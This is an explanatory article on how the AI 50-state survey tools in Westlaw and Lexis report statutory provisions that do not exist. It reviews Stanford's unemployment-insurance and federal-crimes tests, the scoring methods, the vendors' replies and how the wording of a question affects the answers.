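# False positives in commercial legal AI: when research tools report statutory provisions that the law does not contain

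## Statutory surveys and the AI tools that produce them

A statutory survey is a list showing whether and how each jurisdiction's statutes deal with one legal question. In the United States the usual form is the 50-state survey, which has a row for each state and, ideally, a citation to the section of the code that supports each answer. Lawyers have long compiled these surveys by hand. Since 2024 two legal research services, Westlaw (owned by Thomson Reuters) and Lexis (owned by LexisNexis), have introduced tools that search the codes and draft the survey with a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The tools are fast, but they sometimes report a rule that a state's statutes do not contain, an error known as a false positive.

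Surveys help people who have to deal with the laws of many jurisdictions at once. A company with staff in thirty states may want one before it rewrites its leave policy. Thomson Reuters' *Use Jurisdictional Surveys* lists litigation strategy, compliance, spotting policy trends and advising on business decisions among the uses. LexisNexis' *Cut Multi-State Legal Research from Weeks to Minutes with Lexis+ AI* (2025), which is aimed at company lawyers, adds drafting multi-state contracts. Federal agencies need surveys to oversee state-run programs, and legislators need them to find out what other states have enacted.

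Researchers can often use a statutory survey that an expert has already compiled. The law library of the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2024) advises that this can save "an inordinate amount of time", and notes that Lexis and Westlaw have surveys on hundreds of topics. Where no survey exists, someone has to read the codes, and the relevant sections can be hard to find because states word their statutes differently. UNC Law Library's *Try Westlaw's Jurisdictional Surveys to Compile Laws Across US Jurisdictions* (2019) gives the example of statutes on the recording of land sales. A search for "race-notice", the lawyers' name for one common recording rule, will miss states whose codes express their rule in other words. The right section can also be hard to interpret once found. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026), by the Stanford researchers Afane, Hariri and colleagues, points to statutory definitions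 that depart from ordinary usage and to cross-references to other parts of the code, so a researcher may have to read several other sections to understand one.

Estimates of the time needed to produce a statutory survey by hand vary widely. Thomson Reuters, which sells a faster alternative, estimates 10 to 20 hours. Hariri and Ho (2025), in *AI for Statutory Simplification*, cite the legal scholar Scott Burris's estimate of about three months for a thoroughly researched survey. The shorter estimate probably describes a working list for one client's question, and the longer one a dataset that other people will rely on.

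### Unemployment insurance as a test field

Most of the evidence on how well AI tools perform this task comes from unemployment insurance (UI), which pays cash to workers who lose their jobs through no fault of their own. The Congressional Research Service's *The Fundamentals of Unemployment Compensation* explains that federal taxes under the Federal Unemployment Tax Act (FUTA) and state payroll taxes fund the program. The states set the specifics in their own statutes and administer the benefits, while the US Department of Labor supervises. There are 53 programs, including those of the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico and the Virgin Islands.

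This arrangement produces similar but not identical statutes. Every state has to address the same minimum set of issues, and, as Hariri and Ho note, legislatures modeled many provisions on FUTA. Colorado's definition of an employer, for instance, follows the federal wording almost phrase for phrase. Other states lowered the federal thresholds or added exceptions. A tool that surveys these statutes therefore has to detect small departures from the common text and determine when there are none.

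The field also has something close to an answer key, the *Comparison of State Unemployment Insurance Laws*, which the U.S. Department of Labor publishes each year. According to the department's *State Law Information* page, it covers the workers whom each program protects, their eligibility for benefits and the methods of financing, among other matters. Each edition describes the law on a single date, and the *Comparison of State Unemployment Laws 2022* (2022) gives it as of January 1 of that year. Its eight chapters run from coverage and financing through eligibility and overpayments to appeals and temporary disability insurance. Hariri and Ho report that about half a dozen lawyers spend roughly six months on the work. They define the legal questions, look for divergence from federal law, and update the tables for recent legislation, regulations and court decisions.

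The result is about 200 pages long and contains 86 tables. Most have 53 rows, one per program, and on average just over two columns. An entry may be a number, a yes or no, or a few words, sometimes with a footnote. The table on the definition of "employer", however, includes only the states that depart from the federal test. Alaska's entry reads "Any time", Arkansas's "1 employee" and California's "Over $100". The U.S. Department of Labor also issues a much shorter summary table, *Significant Provisions of State Unemployment Insurance Laws* (2026), where the federal test appears in state rows. For example, Alabama's entry for the size of payroll that makes an employer liable is "20 weeks or $1,500 in any qtr".

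Hariri and Ho turned the 2023 edition of the *Comparison* into LaborBench, a set of test questions. They rewrote each column heading as a question and repeated it for every jurisdiction. For example, a table on tax withholding became a question about whether a claimant in a given state can choose to have state income tax withheld from benefits. Where a table covers only some states, as the employer table does, they entered "no" for the rest. Afane and colleagues later tested the Westlaw and Lexis tools on 1,647 yes-or-no questions of 40 types from LaborBench.

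The *Comparison* has some drawbacks as an answer key. It does not cite the statutes behind its entries, so readers who doubt an entry have to find the law on their own. Some entries rest on a regulation or an agency's interpretation, which a search of statutes alone cannot find. The survey is also incomplete, so a tool's "yes" may be right even where the *Comparison* has no matching entry.

### The two products

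Thomson Reuters (2024) announced AI Jurisdictional Surveys on October 16, 2024, as part of Westlaw Precision with CoCounsel (CoCounsel is the company's AI assistant). The user selects jurisdictions from a menu and types a question. As of August 2026, the company's help page, *AI jurisdictional surveys*, recommends a single short question without background facts or phrases such as "which states". To find out which states permit online sports betting, for example, a user would simply ask whether it is legal. The tool returns an expandable menu of results by jurisdiction, with links to the authorities in Westlaw.

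Thomson Reuters has since changed the products and plans around the tool. LawNext's *Thomson Reuters Launches CoCounsel Legal with Agentic AI and Deep Research Capabilities* (2025) reported the August 2025 launch of CoCounsel Legal and Westlaw Advantage, which the company described as the final version of Westlaw. AI Jurisdictional Surveys kept its name. In February 2026 Thomson Reuters' *Legal Research Tools* offered it under the plan "Westlaw Edge with AI-Assisted Research" and advertised surveys in minutes that are "always current and always reliable with KeyCite". By June 2026 Thomson Reuters' *Westlaw Edge with AI-Assisted Research* listed it among tools that deliver "rapid, accurate results". KeyCite, Westlaw's system of flags for later legal developments, can warn a lawyer that a statute has changed, but its flags do not show whether the statute answers the question.

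Two older Westlaw products have confusingly similar names. Jurisdictional Surveys, without the "AI", finds statutes through Westlaw's index tags and uses no generative model. 50 State Surveys is a library of more than 580 ready-made statutory surveys, which Thomson Reuters updates once a year. Some of the advertising that Afane and colleagues attribute to Westlaw's AI surveys, including the offer to compare all states "with one easy search", comes from *50 State Surveys*, Thomson Reuters' page for the ready-made library. Their quotation about a "secret sauce" cites a page on the index-based tool. These misattributions do not affect their test results, and the company's promises for the AI tool itself are about as strong.

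On September 26, 2025, LexisNexis described its version, Survey of Laws and Regulations, as a function of Protégé, the AI assistant in Lexis+ AI. The user types a request in ordinary language, such as a 50-state survey on excise tax collection, and may choose among suggested refinements. The tool then produces a chart with a short summary for each state and citations that link to the full text. The user can export the chart to Excel or PDF. LexisNexis promises to turn a multi-day project into "a quick background task with validated results", but the same page explains that attorneys validate the results themselves by clicking on the links. On October 1, LexisNexis (2025) recommended the surveys for employment law compliance, among other uses.

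The Lexis platform also has a new name. LawFuel's *LexisNexis Unveils Lexis+ with Protégé* (2026) reproduces the company's release of February 24, 2026, which announced Lexis+ with Protégé as the next step from Lexis+ AI. UNC Law Library's *Coming Soon* (2026), dated April 27, describes the survey function as a new feature of "Protégé Ask" that had been open only to faculty as of March. Afane and colleagues presented their study in early March 2026, so their results concern the earlier versions, under the names "Westlaw AI" and "Lexis+ AI". Those versions limited Westlaw queries to 300 characters and Lexis queries to 5,000.

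The UNC librarians gave the Lexis and Westlaw AI tools the same broad request, for a 50-state survey on intentional infliction of emotional distress, a ground for suing over outrageous conduct that comes mostly from court decisions, not statutes. For most states, Lexis reported "no statutes or regulations identified". Westlaw returned results for more jurisdictions. For California, it noted that the statutes do not directly define the claim and supplied other material that might be relevant. The librarians tried only one prompt and did not check the entries against the codes, but the results suggest that Westlaw is more likely than Lexis to fill in an entry when the statutes mostly do not answer the question.

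Four other AI products and a group of practicing lawyers all struggled with a 50-state survey in *VLAIR* (2025), a study by the testing company Vals AI. None of the products came from Thomson Reuters or LexisNexis, and the lawyers worked without generative AI. The survey was the only one among the study's 200 research questions. One product timed out, and another summarized a secondary source without looking up each state's law. The lawyers and ChatGPT got the substance right but cited only a handful of public sources. Vals AI expected much better results from a workflow designed to search all fifty states, which is what Westlaw and Lexis sell.

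### How the tools find an answer

The basic design is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a document store and a language model answers from the passages found. Neither vendor discloses the details of its system, but the version that Hariri and Ho built for their own experiments shows the usual steps. They cut each section of the state codes into pieces of up to 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). In most of their experiments, software then converted the question and every piece into lists of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar content, and picked the five pieces closest to the question. It added the full sections containing those pieces to the model's instructions so that the model would work from the actual statute instead of from memory. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) examined commercial legal research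 tools and found that RAG appeared to improve answers to legal questions, but that false statements persisted at significant levels.

### Three kinds of wrong yes

Suppose a survey asks which states let workers keep their unemployment benefits while they serve on a jury. State A has a section that allows this, and State B does not. If the tool answers yes for State B, it has wrongly reported that a statute contains a feature, which is a false positive. If it answers no for State A, it has wrongly reported that a statute lacks a feature, which is a false negative. A false positive tends to come with a citation that the reader can open, but a false negative usually gives the reader nothing to check.

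A yes answer can be wrong in different ways, some of which take more checking to detect than others. The crudest error is to cite law that does not exist. In an example from Magesh and colleagues, Westlaw's AI research tool cited a paragraph of the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure as stating that certain deadlines are jurisdictional, meaning that a court has no power to overlook them. The rules contain no such paragraph, as anyone who looks for it will discover.

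A false provision is harder to catch when its citation is misgrounded, meaning that the cited source exists but does not support the statement attached to it. Afane and colleagues asked which states let an employer pay extra money into the unemployment fund to earn a lower tax rate. Westlaw AI included Tennessee, adding that employers there must pay within 120 days of the start of the rate year and generally cannot get the money back. It cited section 50-7-403 of the state code, which deals with how the state calculates an employer's "reserve ratio", a figure used in setting tax rates. The section contains nothing about voluntary payments, a 120-day deadline or refunds. A lawyer who checked only that the link opened a Tennessee statute on unemployment tax rates would have missed the error.

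In the remaining kind of error, the tool reports that a state departs from a federal rule when the state has adopted it. The state section exists, and the tool may even quote it correctly, but the comparison is false. For example, Westlaw AI reported that states defined "employer" differently from FUTA when they had copied its thresholds for who counts as one. Readers will not catch this mistake by reading the state statute unless they also check the federal text.

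The harm depends on who relies on the answer. An employer that believed the Tennessee answer might set money aside for the payment, budget for a lower tax rate, and learn only from the state agency that no such option exists. A company that mistook a copied federal definition for a local one might write a separate compliance rule for a state that needs none, and a legislator could cite the same row as proof that other states have departed from federal law. A careful lawyer avoids these mistakes by reading the statute behind every "yes", but in a 50-state survey that can mean reading dozens of statutes, which uses up much of the time the tool was supposed to save.

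## How often the tools report provisions that do not exist

The more often a survey's yes answers are wrong, the more rereading it needs. Afane and colleagues appear to have made the only large measurement of this error rate for the survey tools in Westlaw and Lexis. About half of Westlaw AI's yes answers disagreed with the Department of Labor's *Comparison*. Slightly under a third of Lexis+ AI's yes answers did, but the tool found only 29 percent of the provisions the *Comparison* lists.

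### How the 2026 test worked

LaborBench has 1,647 questions of 40 types, but not every state has a question of each type. Each type covers about 41 jurisdictions on average, and Michigan has only 31 questions.

Afane and colleagues put these questions to Lexis+ AI, Westlaw AI and STARA (Statutory Research Assistant), a Stanford research tool in which a language model classifies statutory provisions one by one. With Lexis+ AI, they used the option that surveys all states at once and counted a state missing from the resulting list as a "no". With Westlaw AI, they shortened the background information to fit the input box and asked for "true" or "false". For comparison, they also reprinted scores that Hariri and Ho had obtained with their own RAG systems.

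The *Comparison* has gaps, so when a tool answers yes and the *Comparison* says no, the answer is only an apparent false positive until someone checks the statute. All the scores and error counts in the next two subsections are calculated as if the *Comparison* were correct.

### What the scores measure

Every answer falls into one of four groups. Write TP for the number of correct yes answers (true positives), FP for wrong yes answers (false positives), TN for correct no answers (true negatives) and FN for wrong no answers (false negatives). The four scores are then:

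- accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + TN + FN)
- precision = TP / (TP + FP)
- recall = TP / (TP + FN)
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right. Precision is the share of yes answers that are right, and recall is the share of existing provisions that the tool finds. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high.

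The question about voluntary payments, on which Westlaw AI reported a Tennessee rule that does not exist, shows how the scores work. The *Comparison* lists 28 states that let employers pay extra for a lower tax rate. Westlaw AI answered yes for 40 states, including 24 of the 28. Its precision was therefore 24/40, or 0.60, and its recall was 24/28, or 0.86, which gives an F1 of 0.71. Lexis+ AI named only eight states, all of them on the list, so its precision was 1.00, but its recall was 0.29 and its F1 was 0.44. For this question, Afane and colleagues checked the 16 extra states that Westlaw AI had named and found that it was wrong about all of them.

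High recall is meaningful only if the tool also answers no when it should. A tool that answers yes to every question has no false negatives (FN = 0), so its recall is a perfect 1.00 even if it examines no text. Its precision is the share of questions whose correct answer is yes.

The overall results were as follows.

| System | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | Apparent false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
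| Westlaw AI | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 596 |
| Lexis+ AI | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 97 |
| STARA | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 181 |
| RAG systems of Hariri and Ho | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.67 | not given |

Westlaw AI's 596 errors came from many questions, not just one or two badly chosen ones. They average about 15 per question type, and the tool made between 12 and 21 errors in each of the five types that Afane and colleagues describe in most detail.

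### How readily each tool says yes

Precision alone does not show how often a tool answers yes when the correct answer is no. That rate also depends on how many questions have no as the correct answer. The study does not report that number, but its published figures allow an estimate.

When the *Comparison* indicated that a state did not have a provision, Westlaw AI reported one at least six times in ten. This rate can be estimated from the tool's reported scores. A precision of 0.50 means that about half of its yes answers were right, so there were about 596 right ones and 596 wrong ones. With a recall of 0.91, the 596 right answers are 91 percent of the provisions listed in the *Comparison*, which puts the total at about 655. If the tool answered all 1,647 questions, the listed answer to the other 992 was no, and it wrongly said yes to 596 of them, or 60 percent. The reported accuracy of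 58 percent implies a somewhat smaller set of questions. The 596 wrong yes answers and about 59 wrong no answers make 655 errors, which would be 42 percent of about 1,560 questions. The listed answer would then be no for only about 905 questions, and the error rate on those would be 66 percent.

The same method gives a rate of about one in ten for Lexis+ AI, a little under one in five for STARA, and about 45 percent for the RAG systems of Hariri and Ho. Those RAG systems ran on language models from 2024, several of them small and cheap, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Westlaw AI was thus more prone to a false yes than these research prototypes, though they had the easier task of searching only the unemployment insurance parts of the codes.

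Westlaw AI answered yes to roughly three quarters of the questions and Lexis+ AI to about one fifth. According to the *Comparison*, the correct answer was yes for about two fifths. A reader of a finished survey learns rather little from a yes by Westlaw AI, which raises the chance that a given state has a given provision only from about 40 percent to 50. A no from Westlaw AI is more informative, since about 85 percent of its no answers were right.

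Lexis+ AI shows the reverse pattern. Its yes answers were right 69 percent of the time and its no answers perhaps 60 to 67 percent, little better than guessing no for every state. Asked which states may deduct overpaid food stamps from a worker's unemployment benefits, for example, the tool named only three. All three were correct, but it missed others, including Alabama. A lawyer who used such a list to decide where a client has a duty would overlook most of the states that impose it. Afane and colleagues attribute the omissions to a preference for speed over completeness, a plausible guess that outsiders cannot confirm.

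These proportions also make the accuracy scores less impressive. A program that answered no to every question would score between 0.57 and 0.60, while Westlaw AI scored 0.58 and Lexis+ AI 0.64.

A smaller experiment also supports this. Afane and colleagues asked 24 questions about whether states exclude elected officials, members of the National Guard or people in policymaking posts from unemployment insurance. They asked each question twice, once in a survey of all states and once in a query about three states. Westlaw AI answered yes all 48 times, which was wrong for seven of the 24 questions. Lexis+ AI changed its answer on 12 of them. Repeating a query would have given a user more confidence in Westlaw AI, but its answers were consistent only because it always answered yes.

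### Weaknesses of the study

The researchers corrected only STARA's score for errors in the *Comparison*. They checked all 181 of STARA's apparent false positives against the statutes, found that most were right, and raised its accuracy from 0.83 to 0.92. They did not do this for the commercial tools, because Westlaw AI had too many errors to review and its answers were long. The fair comparison with Westlaw AI's 0.58 is therefore STARA's uncorrected 0.83. A correction would probably not raise Westlaw AI's score much, since in three question types that the researchers did check, only 5 of its 47 apparent false positives turned out to be right. A correction could even lower Lexis+ AI's score, because the tool now gets credit for a correct "no" whenever it misses a provision that the *Comparison* also misses.

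The researchers also have a stake in the result. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, co-wrote this study and the studies that introduced STARA and LaborBench, and Emaan Hariri worked on both LaborBench and the 2026 test. STARA also had some advantages. The team wrote keyword filters for it, fitted to the batches of questions, which narrowed its search to provisions on unemployment insurance. It received the full background for each question, while Westlaw AI received a shortened version. Lexis+ AI also received the full text, so short prompts cannot explain its low score. These facts cast little doubt on the commercial tools' error counts, which anyone with a subscription could try to reproduce, but they make the gap between those tools and STARA a less reliable guide to how good the underlying technology is.

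Some questions did not fit in Westlaw's input box. Afane and colleagues acknowledge this but do not say how many. The estimate of about 1,560 questions, based on the published scores, suggests that the tool may have missed around 90, although an error in one of the reported figures could also explain the gap.

The study gives two different F1 scores for its baseline, an imaginary tool that answers yes to every question. The score is 0.67 in the results table and 0.73 in the introduction. If p is the share of questions whose listed answer is yes, an always-yes tool has a precision of p and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 2p/(1 + p). An F1 of 0.67 requires half of the answers to be yes, and 0.73 requires about 57 percent. The error counts imply only 40 to 43 percent, which puts the baseline between 0.57 and 0.60. Afane and colleagues conclude that both commercial tools did worse than the baseline.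 That is true of Lexis+ AI, with its F1 of 0.41, on any of these figures. Westlaw AI's 0.64 is below both published baselines but slightly above the one that the counts imply. The comparison is not very meaningful in any case, because F1 gives no credit for correctly answering no and so favors a tool that rarely does.

The study wrongly labels the row for RAG systems as the best model that Hariri and Ho tested, but the numbers match the average of all their RAG set-ups. The best F1 among those set-ups was 0.69 and the best accuracy was 0.72, from two different combinations of search method and language model. The error makes STARA's lead over RAG systems look larger than it was, and makes Westlaw AI look closer to them than it was.

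The test has other limits. It covers one field of law, and the tools may do better or worse elsewhere. LaborBench reflects the 2023 edition of the *Comparison*, while the vendors keep their codes up to date, so if a state has since changed its law, a correct answer could be scored as an error. A correct reading of the statutes can also appear wrong when an entry rests on regulations. The scores are less certain than the number of questions suggests, because the 1,647 questions are not independent and a tool that misunderstands one type of question is likely to repeat the mistake across states.

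None of these faults comes close to explaining the 596 apparent false positives. Even if a quarter of those results were correct, Westlaw AI would still have invented or misread a provision more than 400 times.

### Invented sections in a survey of federal crimes

The mistakes in the unemployment insurance test mostly involved real statutes that did not answer the question. An earlier Stanford test found citations to law that does not exist. In *What Is the Law?* (2025), Surani, Gailmard and colleagues asked Westlaw's AI Jurisdictional Surveys to list every section of the United States Code that defines a crime. They gave the same task to STARA and to two general research agents that browse the web and write reports, OpenAI Deep Research and Gemini Deep Research.

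Nobody knows exactly how many federal crimes there are, so Surani and colleagues used a reference list from researchers at the Heritage Foundation and the Mercatus Center, who had searched the code in 2019 for phrases typical of criminal statutes. The list contained 1,469 sections after repealed and misplaced entries were removed. Because results varied between attempts, Surani and colleagues ran the query three times on each commercial system and kept the run with the highest recall.

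Even in its best run, Westlaw's tool found only 7.2 percent of the listed crimes. Its precision was 0.415, against 0.88 for OpenAI's agent and 0.89 for Google's. The tool also cited 121 sections of the United States Code that do not exist.

The figure of 0.415 is an upper bound on the true precision. To save labor, the researchers read only the sections that appeared neither on the reference list nor in STARA's results. They counted the others as correct, although STARA makes some mistakes.

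The study reports that Westlaw's tool found 113 provisions. This must be the number of correct ones, since a list of 113 results could not include 121 nonexistent sections. At a precision of 0.415, the full list would have had about 272 entries, about 159 of them wrong. If all 121 nonexistent sections come from this run, they make up about three quarters of the errors and more than two fifths of everything the tool returned.

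The task partly explains the low recall. Thomson Reuters built the tool to answer one question for each of many jurisdictions, but this query required well over a thousand answers from a single jurisdiction. The two web agents, which also stop after gathering a limited number of sources, found only 4 and 14 percent of the crimes. STARA, which went through the candidate provisions systematically, found 99.8 percent. In the unemployment insurance test, a single yes per state was enough, so the same Westlaw tool could reach a recall of 0.91.

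The invented sections are harder to excuse, because a system that searches a database of statutes should be able to check that a section is in the database before citing it. It is unknown why Westlaw's tool did not do so. Because the request was for such a long list, the language model may have used up the retrieved passages and generated the remaining entries from what it learned in training.

### Earlier tests of legal research chatbots

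The vendors released their survey tools after a dispute over their general research assistants. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh and colleagues asked three of those assistants just over 200 legal questions between March and May 2024. The questions ranged from bar exam problems to disagreements between appeals courts, and 22 rested on a false premise. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters product that draws on practice guides, each gave false or misleading information in about 17 percent of answers. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research did so in 33 percent.

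These rates use a strict definition of "hallucination", which covers any answer that contains a false statement or a misgrounded citation, meaning one to a real source that does not support the claim. Vendors had sometimes used the word more narrowly. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" citations, which was defensible only in that its links led to real documents. Magesh and colleagues argue that misgrounded answers may be more dangerous than invented cases because they are harder to spot.

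By this definition, the 2026 test was incomplete, because it scored only whether the yes or no was right. The researchers mainly checked answers that disagreed with the *Comparison*, so Westlaw AI could get credit for a correct yes while citing an irrelevant section. That probably happened fairly often, because the tool answered yes to most questions and frequently cited the wrong law when it was mistaken. Under the stricter standard of *Hallucination-Free?*, fewer than half of its yes answers might have passed.

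The percentages from the two studies are not directly comparable. A yes-or-no survey entry can contain only one error, while an answer in the 2024 test could contain several statements and failed if any of them was false. Longer answers therefore had more chances to fail, and Westlaw's averaged 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI.

### How the vendors replied

Thomson Reuters objected to the first version of the 2024 study, which tested Ask Practical Law AI but not AI-Assisted Research. Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024) quoted the company's statement that the researchers had used the product for research on primary law, "which is not its intended use". The objection was partly fair, but Ho said in LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) that the team had asked three times for access to AI-Assisted Research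 without success. When the researchers later tested it, it hallucinated nearly twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI but also answered many more questions correctly.

According to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024), Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management, wrote that Thomson Reuters's internal tests had shown approximately 90 percent accuracy, "based on how our customers use it", compared with 42 percent in the Stanford study. In its response to the updated study, Thomson Reuters praised the aims of the research and described tests in which lawyers graded answers to hundreds of real-world questions.

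Different questions or standards could account for part of the gap between 42 and 90 percent, since the Stanford team required an answer to be both correct and properly cited. Trick questions do not explain the gap, because the tools in *Hallucination-Free?* were most accurate on questions with false premises and did worse on those closer to lawyers' everyday work. Even at 90 percent accuracy, a survey tool would get about five of the fifty states wrong.

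LexisNexis (2024) welcomed the study, pointing out that Lexis+ AI had answered 65 percent of the questions accurately, more than three times the rate of Ask Practical Law AI. This was correct, but about half of the remaining 35 percent of answers contained false or misleading information.

Neither company appears to have published a reply to the 2026 study of the survey tools. They could reasonably object to the shortened Westlaw prompts, the uncorrected answer key or the age of the tested versions. Rerunning the 1,647 questions on the current products would settle more than debating these objections.

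### The missing market leaders and later products

Vals AI's October 2025 report on legal research could have provided an outside check, but Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* pointed out that all the market leaders were absent. An earlier Vals AI report on other legal tasks had included Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel. Vendors may withdraw from these tests before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reported that at least one major vendor took part and then did not want its results made public. This rule will tend to make the benchmark overstate the industry's performance, because companies with poor scores can withdraw.

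The three specialized legal tools that remained (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) averaged 80 percent for accuracy, the same as ChatGPT, and all four scored higher overall than the lawyers in the study. On the 14 questions that involved the law of more than one jurisdiction, average scores were 14 points lower than on the rest, and only ChatGPT showed no decline.

Vals AI published a sample question that resembles a small statutory survey, on how many states require hospitals to use a uniform application form for financial assistance. The reference answer listed Colorado, Maryland and New York, with a note that Colorado's program would end on July 1, 2025. ChatGPT correctly identified the two states whose laws were still in effect, but it cited an article instead of the statutes. None of the legal tools found Colorado, and some found none of the three states. The lawyers scored 55 percent.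 The legal tools' mistakes here were omissions, like those of Lexis+ AI. One question is not enough to show that ChatGPT is better at surveys.

Little is known about the versions now on sale. The only later public comparison of the two survey tools seems to be a single-prompt trial that UNC Law Library ran in April 2026. In August, Thomson Reuters (2026) launched Thomson, its first in-house language model, which it developed from an open-source base. If the company's survey tool now uses this model, the tool's error rate may have risen or fallen.

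## How the wording and length of a question affect the answer

Some of the yes answers that the 2026 test counted as wrong came from questions with more than one defensible answer. To have a single answer, a survey question must specify what counts as the feature, which date's law applies, whether an exception to the general rule is enough for a yes, and whether a regulation can count in place of a statute. Otherwise, the answer depends on a choice nobody made deliberately.

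### What a question has to settle

Self-employment assistance lets unemployed people keep their benefits while they start a business. A question about this feature needs to define it, because California and Washington have statutes that authorize such a program but neither state runs one. Afane and colleagues followed the Department of Labor's method and counted an authorizing statute as a yes. That method suits a survey of legislation, but a yes would mislead a laid-off worker in California who wants to enroll.

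A question about whether a state's definition of "employer" differs from the federal one also has to specify whether different exemptions count as a difference. A state can copy the federal thresholds for who counts as an employer and still exempt different groups of farm or household workers.

Exceptions raise the same problem. One LaborBench question is whether a state accepts a search for part-time work from benefit claimants. Colorado does so for claimants with medical documentation that an impairment keeps them from working full-time. Afane and colleagues count this medical exception as a yes. A lawyer who took the question to be about claimants in general would answer no.

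In Utah, Oregon and Nevada, the rule on part-time searches is in regulations or policy documents, not in the statutes. A search of the statutes alone correctly finds no rule, but the Department's *Comparison* lists the answer as yes. The Westlaw and Lexis tools also search regulations, so a user who wants to know what the legislature enacted may get a yes based on an agency's rule.

### Expired rules that remain in the code

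If a question doesn't give a date, a tool can quote the statute correctly and still produce a false positive, because codes often keep old rules along with the dates they cover. The LaborBench questions on how states calculate weekly benefits did not specify whether such rules count.

STARA, the Stanford research tool, reported that Michigan uses a weekly-wage method. It cited section 421.27 of the state code, which sets the benefit at 67 percent of the claimant's average after-tax weekly wage. That formula applies only to benefit years beginning before October 1, 2000, and STARA's answer included the cutoff date. For Indiana, STARA reported a high-quarter method, which bases the benefit on the calendar quarter in which the claimant earned the most. The Indiana provision covers only claims filed before July 2012, and STARA's answer described the method as historical.

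STARA read both texts correctly. Its answers would be right if the question were what the code contains, but they are wrong for someone filing a claim today.

Vermont's code poses a similar problem in its rules on extended benefits, the extra weeks of payments available after regular benefits run out. One paragraph of section 1423 requires a claimant's total wages to be at least one and a half times the wages from their best quarter, but only for benefit years that began between January 3, 1988 and March 7, 1993. The next paragraph sets a different test for later years. A tool that stops at the first matching paragraph will report a requirement that lapsed more than thirty years ago.

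Afane and colleagues classified 44 of STARA's yes answers as reasoning errors and traced many of them to expired provisions. They reviewed only STARA's answers in full, so it is unknown how many of the commercial tools' errors have the same cause.

### Fitting a question into 300 characters

A tool's character limit restricts how much detail a user can include in a question. Lexis+ AI accepted up to 5,000 characters, but Westlaw AI accepted only 300, or roughly 50 words, so Afane and colleagues had to condense the prompts they gave it.

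The paper prints the full and condensed versions of a question about whether a state's coverage of farm workers differs from the federal rule. The full version has more than 1,500 characters of background alone, while the condensed version, used for Westlaw, has 288 characters in total.

| Element | Lexis+ AI and STARA | Westlaw AI |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll test | $20,000 or more in cash wages in any quarter of the current or preceding year | $20,000 in a quarter |
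| Worker test | At least 10 workers on one day or more a week, in 20 separate weeks | 10 workers in 20 weeks |
| What counts as agricultural labor | A list, from harvesting to cotton ginning and housework on a for-profit farm | Missing |
| What counts as a farm | A list that includes ranches, nurseries, greenhouses and orchards | Missing |
| Treatment of businesses that only resell farm products | Excluded | Missing |
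| What most states do | Follow the federal rule | Missing |
| What counts as a difference | Any variation from the federal thresholds | A difference "in thresholds or weeks" |
| What to answer if the state rule matches | Not spelled out | FALSE |

Afane and colleagues argue that cuts like these put Westlaw AI at a fundamental disadvantage, partly because the short version no longer explains which variations matter. The printed prompts only partly support this. The short version does define a relevant difference, and it tells the model more explicitly than the long one to answer FALSE when the state rule matches the federal one. The cuts to the thresholds are probably more damaging. A statute that copies the federal text refers to one day in each of 20 different weeks, which could look like a departure from the short version's "10 workers in 20 weeks". The short version also doesn't mention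 that most states follow the federal rule, a fact that should make a careful reader slower to answer yes.

The other printed pair contains a mistake. The long version is about whether a state has provisions on alcohol, illegal drugs and testing for them, but the Westlaw version is about whether a state looks beyond a worker's last employer when it denies benefits for gross misconduct. If the researchers only printed the wrong prompt, the scores are unaffected. If they also used it, Westlaw AI's answers to the alcohol and drugs question are meaningless, but this could account for at most about 41 of the tool's 596 apparent false positives, since each question type covers about 41 jurisdictions on average.

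The study cannot show how much the short prompts hurt Westlaw AI's performance, because it does not compare short and long prompts on the same tool. Full background clearly does not eliminate false positives, however. Hariri and Ho gave their RAG systems the explanatory text that accompanies each table in the *Comparison*, and those systems still answered yes to about 45 percent of the questions whose listed answer was no.

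A question can also specify a date and stay within the limit. The following example has about 225 characters and would rule out the old Michigan formula if the tool followed the instructions: "For a benefit year beginning today, does the statute set weekly unemployment benefits as a percentage of the claimant's average weekly wage? Ignore rules limited to earlier benefit years. Count statutes only, not regulations."

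It is unclear whether the limits still apply. Thomson Reuters' *Skill*, the help page for the survey tool, lists two limitations: users cannot download the results, and they need subscriptions to both Westlaw and CoCounsel. It gives no maximum length for a question. LexisNexis has renamed and expanded its product since the test, so the 5,000-character figure may be out of date too.

### When the tool works from a different question

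Thomson Reuters advises customers to write questions very different from those in the test. On its help page, the company recommends using words that are likely to appear in the statutes and warns against commands, which would include the test's "Return TRUE or FALSE". The company could fairly object that the researchers used the tool in a way it discourages.

Following the advice can mean giving up a direct answer, though. In one example on the help page, a user wants to know whether a hospital must let an employee bring a service dog to work, even into patient care areas. The recommended version is a request for the laws on workplace accommodations for service animals. That request may well find the right statutes, but it has no yes-or-no answer, so the user still has to work out whether the hospital must allow the dog.

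A tool can also change the question. For its survey on intentional infliction of emotional distress (IIED), UNC Law Library typed "Create a 50-state survey concerning IIED" into both products. The Lexis tool prompted the librarians for a more specific topic and offered suggestions. They chose one that spelled out the abbreviation and called for a summary of the law in all US jurisdictions. The Westlaw tool used the original wording, so the two surveys started from different requests.

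As a result, the Westlaw tool's output for Minnesota included an assumption that the user wanted guidance on conduct relevant to such claims, and the tool had no entry for Mississippi. The Lexis tool had entries for both states. The librarians also noticed that the substitute terms varied between state entries within the same survey. This is a serious flaw in a survey meant for comparing states, because two states with identical statutes could get different entries.

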